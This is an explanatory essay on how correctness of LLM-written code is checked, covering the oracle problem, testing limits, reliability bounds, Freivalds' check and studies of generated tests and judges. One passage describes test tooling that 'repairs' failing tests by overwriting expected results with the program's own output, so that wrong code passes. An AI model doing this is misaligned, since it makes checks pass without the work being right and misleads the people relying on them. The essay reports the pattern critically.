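# What generated tests, model judges, internal signals and metamorphic testing can and cannot show about code written by language models

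## What does it mean for generated code to be correct, and how is it checked without a proof?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text it is given. Because the training text includes code, the model can also write a function, a feature or a whole application from a description in ordinary language. In 2021 such tools mostly finished a line or a short block while a developer watched. Coding agents now plan, write, run and revise entire features on their own, and many people accept the result with little or no review, as Lahiri describes in *Intent Formalization* (2026). The code tends to look right because it runs, has sensible names and often passes a few tests, but it can still be wrong.

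A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a written statement of its task on every input, but few people write such proofs for everyday code. Most checking takes less work and gives weaker evidence, either by sampling the program's behaviour on some inputs or by estimating the chance of an error from the code or the model that wrote it. These methods are probabilistic checks, and any of them can pass wrong code. How strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how often the check passes wrong code, and also on what "wrong" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

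### Intent, specification and behaviour

Take a small request about a list of whole numbers: "return the sum of the odd values at even positions". It is a shortened version of a task in HumanEval, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with tests attached) of 164 Python problems. Python numbers positions from 0. In the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the values at positions 0 and 2 are 5 and 7, both odd, and the answer is 12. Someone who counts from 1, as most people do away from a keyboard, finds 8 and 1 at positions 2 and 4. Only the 1 is odd, so the answer is 1. In code the two readings differ by a few characters:

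```python
def count_from_zero(values):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(values)
               if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 != 0)

def count_from_one(values):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(values, start=1)
               if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 != 0)
```

Models do make this mistake. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) prints a generated program that steps through the wrong positions. CodeLlama 7B, an older coding model, gave that program a higher probability than the correct one, and asking the model how confident it was did not put the correct one first either. In *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026), a small model trained with one method failed the task in all 16 attempts, even though its prompt contained three sample answers, including the 12 above. The same model trained with another method succeeded in all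 16. Tiwari and colleagues chose this example because the gap was so large. Without the sample answers, a careful person could make the same mistake.

Whether the program that counts from 1 is wrong depends on whether its behaviour is compared with the intent or with the specification. The behaviour is what the program does on every allowed input. The intent is what the person who asked for the code wants it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is a written statement of what the code must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Suppose the person wanted positions counted from 0. The sentence that specifies the program permits counting from either 0 or 1, so the program satisfies a fair reading of the specification but misses the intent. Comparing the code with the sentence more carefully would not reveal this, because the sentence does not include the starting number.

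Requests for code are often ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person wants [1, 2, 3, 4] and another wants both 2s removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

A program can also behave differently from its specification when the specification has no flaw. Suppose the person adds "count from 0", and a programmer tests for odd numbers by checking whether division by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. This works for negative numbers in Python, but in Java dividing −3 by 2 leaves a remainder of −1, so the test skips every negative odd number. The Java program is therefore right on all lists of positive numbers but wrong on [−3].

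Correctness depends only on allowed inputs. HumanEval's wording specifies a non-empty list, so what the program does with an empty one doesn't affect whether it is correct. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) treats inputs outside the request as a practical hazard, because a test that uses one can still look consistent if its expected result comes from running code.

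### The oracle problem

The hard part of testing a program is knowing what it should return. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. The first three are usually easy to set up. Anyone can act as the oracle when the input is a list of four numbers, but nobody has the best answer available to check a program that plans routes for ten thousand parcels. Some programs are written because nobody knew the answer.

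This difficulty is called the oracle problem, and it is much older than language models. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They define an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but note that it is unavailable outside trivial cases. Testers rely instead on a formal specification, an older version of the program, a second program, or the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. Where none of these is available, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

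A language model can generate thousands of test inputs, but each test also needs a correct expected result. *Nexus* (2025) reports a small study in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now dated model, wrote tests from task descriptions, and people then traced the cause of each incorrect test. On HumanEval, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result and only 11% had a bad input. On LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, wrong expected results accounted for 80%. A stronger model will write fewer incorrect tests, but the split suggests that the main difficulty is working out the expected result.

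Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model either writes the oracle or acts as one. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification. The reviewers advise asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. A test that requires the output 12 for the input [5, 8, 7, 1] looks just as authoritative as a test that requires 1, even though one might rest on a sentence the user wrote and the other on a habit the model picked up in training.

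Many users have even less to go on: one generated program, one request in ordinary language, and no tests, examples or feedback. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) starts from this situation.

### Five kinds of check

A generated test is an input and an expected result, both written by a language model from the request and sometimes also from the code. A test runner then executes the program and reports whether it passes each test. Some systems then use the tests to choose among candidate programs, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes. If the model that writes the test counts positions from 1, as the faulty program does, it will give 1 as the expected result for [5, 8, 7, 1], and the faulty program will pass. Showing the model the code adds another risk, because generated tests tend to record what the code does instead of what somebody intended, as *On the Risks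 of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports from earlier experiments.

A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the code and returns a verdict, sometimes with a score or a written reason. In its simplest form, it doesn't run the code. A judge with the same interpretation of "even positions" as the faulty program will miss the error.

Some predictors of correctness use a model's internal signals instead of the text it writes. As a model processes code, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers collect hidden states for programs already labelled right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. Given the hidden states for a new program, the probe returns a score. This requires access to the model's internals, which rules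 out models available only through a company's service. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early predictor of this type ranked the right program above the wrong one in the running example, without executing either.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about what must happen to a program's output when its input changes in a known way. The tester runs the program on the original and the changed input and checks whether the two outputs break the rule, without needing to know the correct output for either. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, where multiplying e^0.3 by e^−0.3 must give 1, whatever the value of e^0.3 is. For the list task, one such rule is that appending an even number must leave the sum unchanged. Both programs obey it, so this relation cannot tell them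 apart.

Finally, one can run several programs written for the same request on the same inputs and report where their outputs differ, or which output is most common. This extends Davis and Weyuker's "pseudo-oracle", a second version of the program written by a different team or in a different programming language. A language model can produce more versions with little effort, but programs from one model can share the same mistake. For example, ten programs that all count from 1 will agree on the answer 1, even if that answer is wrong. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank a consensus among one model's own programs below a comparison with an independently developed program.

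### False acceptance, false rejection and AUROC

A check can accept wrong code (a false acceptance) or reject correct code (a false rejection). False rejections happen for mundane reasons. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) manually examined oracles from two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's oracles often rejected correct code because they overcomplicated a simple comparison, and one of StarCoder's did not compile because it relied on a method that did not exist.

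Suppose a check examines 1,000 programs, with these invented counts:

| | Check passes it | Check flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 760 | 40 (false rejections) | 800 |
| Program is wrong | 50 (false acceptances) | 150 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the check accepts, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Either rate alone is nearly useless for judging a check, because a check that accepts every program has a false rejection rate of zero even though it catches no wrong ones.

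The user wants to know how likely a program is to be wrong once it has passed, which neither rate measures. Here, 50 of the 810 programs that passed are wrong, about 6%. If a weaker model gets only 200 programs right and 800 wrong, the same check, with the same two rates, passes 190 of the correct ones and 200 of the wrong ones, so more than half of the programs it passes are wrong.

Many checks return a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which a program passes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct program scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong program, the correct one scores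 higher in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

This check's AUROC is 0.83 whatever the cutoff, but the cutoff determines which mistakes it makes. At 0.65, it flags both wrong programs and one of the three correct ones. At 0.3, it passes all three correct programs and one of the two wrong ones.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to spot failed solutions by measuring how far a larger model's token probabilities differed from those of the small model that wrote them. They got AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.49 on mathematics, which they call chance level, and 0.60 on code, which they call weak. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues use a related measure, pairwise accuracy, which compares a right and a wrong program only when both attempt the same task. This is stricter in one respect. Programs for hard tasks fail more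 often, so across a mixture of tasks a score can reach a decent AUROC just by reflecting which tasks are hard, without detecting any faults.

### Correct according to whom?

Filling in the table above requires knowing which programs are correct, which raises the oracle problem again. Most studies decide by running a test suite. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues state that they count a program as correct if it passes the reference suite and incorrect if it fails, and that they assume the benchmark's own solutions are right. By their count, HumanEval has an average of 7.8 tests per task, and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that rely on external software libraries, has 5.6. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues accurately call the suite "a proxy for correctness".

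Some code passes a benchmark's tests but is still wrong, which tends to make a check's measured false acceptance rate too low. In the invented table, for example, 20 of the 800 "correct" programs might contain a fault that the test suite missed. Different checks often miss the same faults, so the check being studied might pass 18 of those 20. Its actual false acceptance rate would then be 68 out of 220, or 31%, but the study would report 25%. The study would also count the other two faulty programs as false rejections, although the check was right to reject them.

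A test suite also enforces one interpretation of the request. HumanEval's tests count positions from 0, so a program that counts from 1 fails them. If the tests counted from 1 instead, the labels on the two programs would be swapped, and a check that preferred the program returning 12 would be scored as wrong.

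## Why can no number of passed tests prove a program right?

A program is correct if it gives the right output on every allowed input, so one wrong output proves it incorrect. A passed test shows only that the program is right on the input tested. The two programs for the list task, one counting positions from 0 and the other from 1, both return 0 for any list of even numbers, so even a million tests on such lists would not distinguish them.

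More careful testing doesn't remove the problem if the tests leave out even one allowed input. Someone can write a wrong program that passes them all by taking a correct program and adding a line that returns a wrong answer on the omitted input. Both programs produce the same test results, so the results can't show which one is correct.

The best-known statement of this comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The line is a corollary to an argument about size, which people usually leave out when they quote it. Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have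 taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all 2^54 to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

Hardware is now fast enough to test all 2^54 pairs in that example, which would take about seven months at a billion tests a second. But many programs now use 32-bit whole numbers, which form 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at the same speed would take about 585 years. The list task has no limit on the number of possible inputs, because a list can have any length.

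Dijkstra's argument is about a black box, a mechanism that the tester can run but not look inside. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure. This matters more for large programs, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p^N. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, is only about 37% likely to be correct.

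### Choosing the right tests

In principle, a single well-chosen input is always enough to test a program, but choosing it requires knowing where the program is wrong, which is what the test was supposed to find out. If the program is wrong, some input exposes the error, and if it is right, any input will do. *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets* (Calude, Jurgensen and Legg, 2000) proves a much more general version of this result for statements about whole numbers, and then explains why it is useless in practice.

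In general, a tester can't even work out how far to search. Suppose some procedure took any mechanically checkable claim about all whole numbers and returned a limit by which the first counterexample must appear, if there is one. Given the claim "this program is still running after n steps", it would return a number of steps by which the program must stop if it ever does. Running the program for that many steps would then show whether it ever stops. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it. So, as Calude and colleagues show, no procedure can compute such a limit for every claim.

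Testers use practical rules instead, such as running every line of the program at least once. Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, give a small program that defeats the common ones. It should return the larger of two numbers:

```python
def maximum(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    else:
        return -a
```

The program correctly returns 1 for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These two tests execute every statement and every path, so any coverage tool would report 100%. But for (2, 5) the program returns −2, which is wrong.

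In the 1970s, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out what a rule for choosing tests would need to make a pass conclusive. All test sets that satisfy the rule must agree on whether the program passes, and for every error, some test set that satisfies the rule must reveal it. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, credit William Howden's 1976 work with the finding that no computable rule meets both requirements. Howden used a simpler definition, in which a test set is reliable for a program if passing it implies that the program meets its specification on every input. No mechanical procedure can, for every program and specification, produce a reliable test set and confirm that it is reliable. This doesn't rule out finding a conclusive test set for one program or for a restricted class of programs.

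An older theorem covers every automatic method, including those that read the code. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that no general method can decide, from a program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program's behaviour has that property or none does. For the list task, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program sums the odd values at even positions. Take any program, A, and write a new one that first runs A and then computes the sum correctly. The new program is correct exactly when A stops. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

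Rice's theorem assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on memory. It rules out only methods that always answer and are always right. A tool can avoid this limit by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs written in a restricted form. Rice notes that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and people do prove particular programs correct. The theorem also applies to model judges and probes, though they make mistakes on programs far simpler than those in the proof.

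A passed test can still prove that a program doesn't contain a specific error, and Morell and Hamlet suggest using tests to eliminate errors this way. A test eliminates an error if the error would have changed the output. For that to happen, the error has to make the program compute something different along the way, and the difference has to survive to the end. Suppose the error is counting from 1. On the list [5, 5], the faulty program picks the second 5 instead of the first, but both programs return 5, so a pass doesn't eliminate the error. On [5, 8, 7, 1], the faulty program returns 1 instead of 12, so an output of 12 eliminates it. Eliminating every possible error would prove the program correct, but an ordinary program has infinitely many possible errors.

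### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Users often don't need proof that a program is right. It may be enough to know that it rarely fails, and random tests provide evidence of that. Let f be the program's failure rate, the share of inputs in real use on which it gives a wrong output. If the tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution as real use, the program passes every test with probability (1 − f)^n.

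To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The 95% means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this program's failure rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what one believed before testing. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, one can solve the equation exactly. Even if HumanEval's eight or so tests per task were drawn at random from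 real use, passing them all would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 31%.

People and models choose test inputs because they are easy to think of or look likely to cause trouble, not at random. This can find faults better than random sampling, but the rule of three assumes random draws, so it then gives no bound on failures in use. The Java program that skips negative odd numbers passes every test that uses only positive numbers, so even a billion randomly drawn lists of positive numbers would show only that it is very reliable on such lists.

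The rule also requires a correct oracle. If the expected results come from someone who wrongly counts positions from 1, the bound applies to how often the program's output differs from that person's answers. The program must also be chosen before testing begins and then left unchanged. If someone repairs the code after a failure, the result is a new program, and its count of passes starts again from zero. Generating programs until one passes also breaks the rule, because that program may have passed by luck.

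Rare faults are hard to find even when all of these conditions hold. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the fault is (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or 99.9%. A tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the program handles ten million requests a day, its users will encounter the fault about ten times a day.

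For software that people's lives depend on, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even a failure rate of 10^−8 per hour would take more than 10^8 hours of testing to establish, which is over 11,000 years.

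Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help much, because each remaining fault tends to be rarer than the last. In a program that Butler and Finelli take from an earlier experiment, six repairs reduced the chance of failing on an input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If one input arrives each month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Flight control software can't benefit from this because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

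In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Such levels are enough for a lot of generated code. Showing that a function fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passed tests on random inputs, which a computer can run in seconds if the function is small. Getting the correct expected result for each test is harder.

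### How much a pass should change one's mind

The failure rate concerns how often a program goes wrong. The chance that a program is right on every input, given that it passed, is a separate matter. A formula gives it for any check, not just for the invented one that examined 1,000 programs. Let p be the chance that the program was correct before anyone checked it, a the share of correct programs that pass, and b the false acceptance rate. Out of all programs, a share of pa are correct and pass, while a share of (1 − p)b are wrong and pass. So:

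P(correct | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the model gets 80% of its programs right and the check passes 95% of correct ones. If the check also passes 40% of wrong ones, a pass raises the chance of correctness from 80% to about 90%. If it passes only 1% of wrong ones, the chance rises to about 99.7%.

The effect of a pass is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that the program is correct are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by a/b, which is 2.4 for the weak check and 95 for the strong one. If a equals b, a pass doesn't change the odds. If there was any chance before the check that the program was wrong, a pass makes correctness certain only if b is exactly zero.

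More tests lower b, but often much more slowly than one would expect, because the first tests catch the easy faults and further tests of the same sort rarely catch the rest. Suppose a model writes 800 correct programs and 200 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 150 fail on one input in ten and 50 fail on one in a million. A hundred random tests, with a perfect oracle, will almost certainly catch all of the 150 and none of the 50. About 850 programs pass, and 94% of them are correct. Another 900 tests leave that figure at 94%, because they will probably catch none of the remaining 50. After a million tests, about 18 of the 50 would still be passing.

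A user might not care about a fault that affects one input in a million. In that case the failure rate is the better measure, and a million passed tests are good evidence that it is low. But if an attacker can choose the input that triggers the fault, its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection.

### When a finite check is conclusive

Dijkstra's "never" has exceptions. The simplest is a program with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. A function of one byte has 256 inputs, and a function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, which would take a few seconds to test at a billion tests a second. Hillel Wayne makes this point in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, and adds that one can limit the claim to fewer inputs. A date function might need to work only for dates within 10,000 years of today, which is about 7.3 million cases. Testing the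 list program on all 11,110 non-empty lists of up to four digits would prove it correct on those lists but not on longer ones. A proof of this kind requires a correct expected result for every case, and a program whose output depends only on its input, not on the clock or on what it did earlier.

Tests can also prove a program right on infinitely many inputs if the tester knows enough about the program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests are enough to show that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known, finite set. If the tester knew that the list program was one of the two versions above, the single test [5, 8, 7, 1] would show which one.

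Polynomials are a more useful case. If the specification and the program both compute polynomials in one variable of degree at most d, and they agree on d + 1 different inputs, then they agree everywhere. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and it is zero at d + 1 points. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere. For example, the sum of the first n squares is a polynomial of degree 3 in n. If a program computes some polynomial of degree at most 3, using exact arithmetic, then four correct outputs, such as 0, 1, 5 and 14 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, prove that it is right for every n.

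The tester has to learn the degree without relying on the tests, usually by reading the code. A program containing the line "if n is 1,000,000, return 0" would pass the same four tests, but it doesn't compute a polynomial of degree 3. Morell and Hamlet list a few other classes of programs for which finite tests are conclusive, including programs that only copy values, add one, set a value to zero and repeat such steps in loops that contain no other loops. They warn that the methods for polynomials and for one family of LISP programs don't easily extend to anything else, because these methods depend on the mathematics of the functions those programs compute.

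There is also a way to get strong guarantees from chance. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast check of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a square grid of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. Someone supplies two matrices A and B along with a third, C, and says that C is their product. Multiplying A by B again in the standard way takes about n^3 multiplications. Freivalds' check takes about 3n^2:

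1. Pick a random list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ, and otherwise pass it.

If C is the right product, the results always match. If C is wrong, the difference D between the true product and C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The two results match in row i only if row i of D, multiplied by r, gives zero. Whatever the other numbers in r are, switching the one at position j between 0 and 1 changes this total by the nonzero entry, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. The check therefore passes a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. Repeating it k times with fresh random lists lowers this to at most 2^−k, which is below one in a million for k = 20.

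In the formula for belief after a pass, a is 1 and b is at most 2^−k. Even if the program that produced C were wrong 99% of the time, passing 20 rounds would make the odds better than 10,000 to 1 that this C is right.

Random tests of a program offer no such bound, because a wrong program can fail on as few as one input in 10^19, and the tester can't know how rare the failures are. With matrices, algebra guarantees that at least half of the possible lists r expose any wrong product, even one with a single wrong entry. The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in real use or what mistakes the program makes. The checker must pick r after it receives C, since otherwise someone could design a wrong C to pass. It also needs exact arithmetic, because rounding errors can make correct results differ slightly.

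When Freivalds' check rejects an answer, the answer is certainly wrong. Failing some metamorphic tests is equally conclusive, but these tests usually give no upper bound on how often wrong code passes.

The check certifies only one answer, so a program that multiplied these two matrices correctly could still get the next pair wrong. The remedy is to run the checker on every answer in use. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea into a general theory of program checking. Their checker takes a program and one input. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with high probability, and if the program's output on this input is wrong, it rejects with high probability. The checker may run the program on other inputs, but it doesn't assume that the program is correct.

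This works well where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For instance, checking a sorted list only requires confirming that it is in order and contains the same items as the original. The list task has no obvious shortcut, since checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it again. Most of what people ask coding agents to build, such as a booking page or a monthly report, has no equation that a correct result must satisfy.

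## How many faults do tests written by a language model catch?

A language model usually writes tests in four steps:

1. Choose inputs, based on the request, the code or both.
2. Predict what a correct program should return for each input, usually without running anything.
3. Run the tests on the program.
4. Repair the tests that don't run, for example because they call a function that doesn't exist.

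Such a test can miss a fault because its input doesn't trigger it. In the list task, a list of even numbers is such an input. A test can also trigger the fault and still pass because its expected result is wrong, as when the test writer counts positions from 1 like the faulty program does. If the model misreads the request, adding more inputs doesn't help, since it will misread the request for those too. The correct program also fails tests with these wrong expected results.

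Older models often wrote tests with wrong expected results. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) ran tests that GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 wrote for HumanEval. Of the 151 errors they found, 64% were failed assertions, where the program's output didn't match the test's expected result.

The repair step can make this worse if the tool also "repairs" tests that ran and failed, by replacing the expected result with whatever the program returned. Every test then passes, even if the program is wrong. Programmers deliberately write such tests as regression tests, to find out whether a later edit changes the program's behaviour. But these tests can't reveal a fault that is already there, because the faulty output has become the expected result.

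### Tests written before and after the code

A model that has seen faulty code may copy the fault into its tests without any such repair. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models and three benchmarks: BigCodeBench, MBPP (974 basic Python tasks) and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one, and at most half, of the benchmark's tests. If several remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests for these programs, and the tool repaired only tests that didn't compile. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's own solution.

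Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. When the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, they detected about 14%. Simply showing the model the code in a new conversation did similar damage. The table gives the loss for each model, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone:

| Model | Description and code shown | Same conversation as the code | Chain-of-thought, code shown |
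|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that it had no effect. They compared it only with tests written from the description alone, but their table allows a rough comparison with the plain prompt that included the code. For four models, the losses under the two prompts differ by at most 1.2 points, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with chain-of-thought. Asking the model to check its own tests afterwards didn't eliminate the loss either. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 written from the description alone, but the larger set detected 7.6 points fewer faults.

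Models that were given the code gained little from also having the description. Tests written from the code alone detected 1.9 points fewer faults than tests written from both, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model.

Tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though their inputs often triggered fewer. This suggests that the models that had seen the code often chose an input that exposed the fault but gave a wrong expected result for it, though the researchers didn't separately measure how many expected results were correct.

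The 25% and 14% detection rates don't apply to errors in general, because the researchers deliberately selected faults that are hard to find and left out programs that crash, which almost any test would catch. The tasks are also short functions, and most of the models are small. The comparison between the two rates is more useful. It supports the simple practice of asking for tests in a new conversation that includes the request but not the code. This works even when the request is poor. On MBPP, tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

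A new conversation doesn't stop the model from misreading the request in the same way again, though.

### What coverage and mutation scores measure

People usually don't know which faults a program contains, so they judge tests by indirect measures. The most common is coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage doesn't measure whether the tests' expected results are right. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests covered more than 95% of lines in most conditions but missed most of the faults.

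A mutation score is more demanding. A tool makes many mutants, each a copy of the program with one small change, and counts the share that make at least one test fail. Take the correct program for the list task and the single test that expects 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1]. Three typical mutants are:

- Select odd positions instead of even ones. The mutant returns 1.
- Select even values instead of odd ones. The mutant returns 0.
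- Replace "and" with "or", so that a value counts if it is odd or at an even position. The mutant returns 13.

All three mutants fail the test, so the mutation score is 100%. But the test would miss the Java fault that skips negative odd numbers, because its list has no negative numbers. None of the mutants resembles that fault, so the score doesn't reflect this omission.

A worse problem is that the tool makes its mutants from whatever program it receives, even a wrong one. If it receives the program that counts from 1, with a test that expects 1, the same three changes produce 12, 8 and 21. All three mutants fail, so the score is again 100%, although the test approves the wrong program. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes in a program's present behaviour, which is only desirable if that behaviour is right.

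Even if the program is right, tests with a high coverage or mutation score can miss cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that checks whether a text is null (missing altogether) or empty. One test with an empty text and one with an ordinary text take both branches, so branch coverage is 100%, but neither test uses null. PIT, a common mutation tool for Java, made mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that raise an error, so its score barely reflects whether tests check those statements.

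To find such gaps, Shi and colleagues had four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) write tests for 895 complex Java functions. They used four prompting methods with each model, which gave 14,320 sets of tests. The models saw the code, which the researchers treated as correct. The researchers then recorded which inputs the tests used and made specific changes to the code to see whether an assertion would fail.

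The tests concentrated on ordinary cases. They used each value of a true-or-false parameter about 93% of the time, but used null in only 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty string or list in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. When the researchers deleted the code inside a catch block, which runs after an error, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. For the default branch of a switch statement, which handles any value not listed, the figure was 31%.

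The assertions were also often too coarse. Many tests evidently checked that a function returned an object but not the values in it, such as a customer's name and address. Replacing the object with null made an assertion fail in 1,339 of 1,620 cases, but replacing it with an object of the right type with default contents did so in only 53 of 163.

Negative and empty inputs were also among the weakest categories in a comparison set of 700 simple functions, so complexity alone doesn't explain the omissions. These omissions matter because faults in handling missing, empty or negative values are easy to introduce and rarely show up in a demonstration. The figures come from planted changes rather than real faults, so they don't give the share of real faults that the tests would miss.

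This study counted an expected result as wrong if it disagreed with the existing code, which the models could read. By that measure, wrong expected results seem rare. Of the 14,320 sets of tests, 3,991 were unusable, mostly because they didn't compile, crashed or contained only a placeholder. A wrong expected result was the cause in 623 sets, which is 15.6% of the unusable sets and 4.4% of all sets. However, a model that only copied what the code does would score perfectly on this measure and never find a fault.

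### Telling correct patches from incorrect ones

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures false rejections as well as detected faults, on larger projects. Its patches (proposed changes to the code) were written by various coding agents for 619 reported problems in real codebases, in ten programming languages. The benchmark contains 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, according to each project's official tests.

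An agent reads the problem report and the unpatched code, and writes tests. The researchers run these tests on the unpatched code, on the project's reference patch and on all the other patches. Earlier benchmarks mostly asked only whether the tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it. The table shows this older measure, the average shares of incorrect patches rejected and correct patches accepted, and the share of problems on which the tests got everything right:

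| Agent's model | Reference patch recognised | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is low partly because the standard is very strict. Each problem averages about 133 patches, and a single wrong verdict on any of them counts as failure. The problems are also harder than usual because those that test-writing agents consistently reproduced were removed. The differences between the top three models in that column aren't statistically significant.

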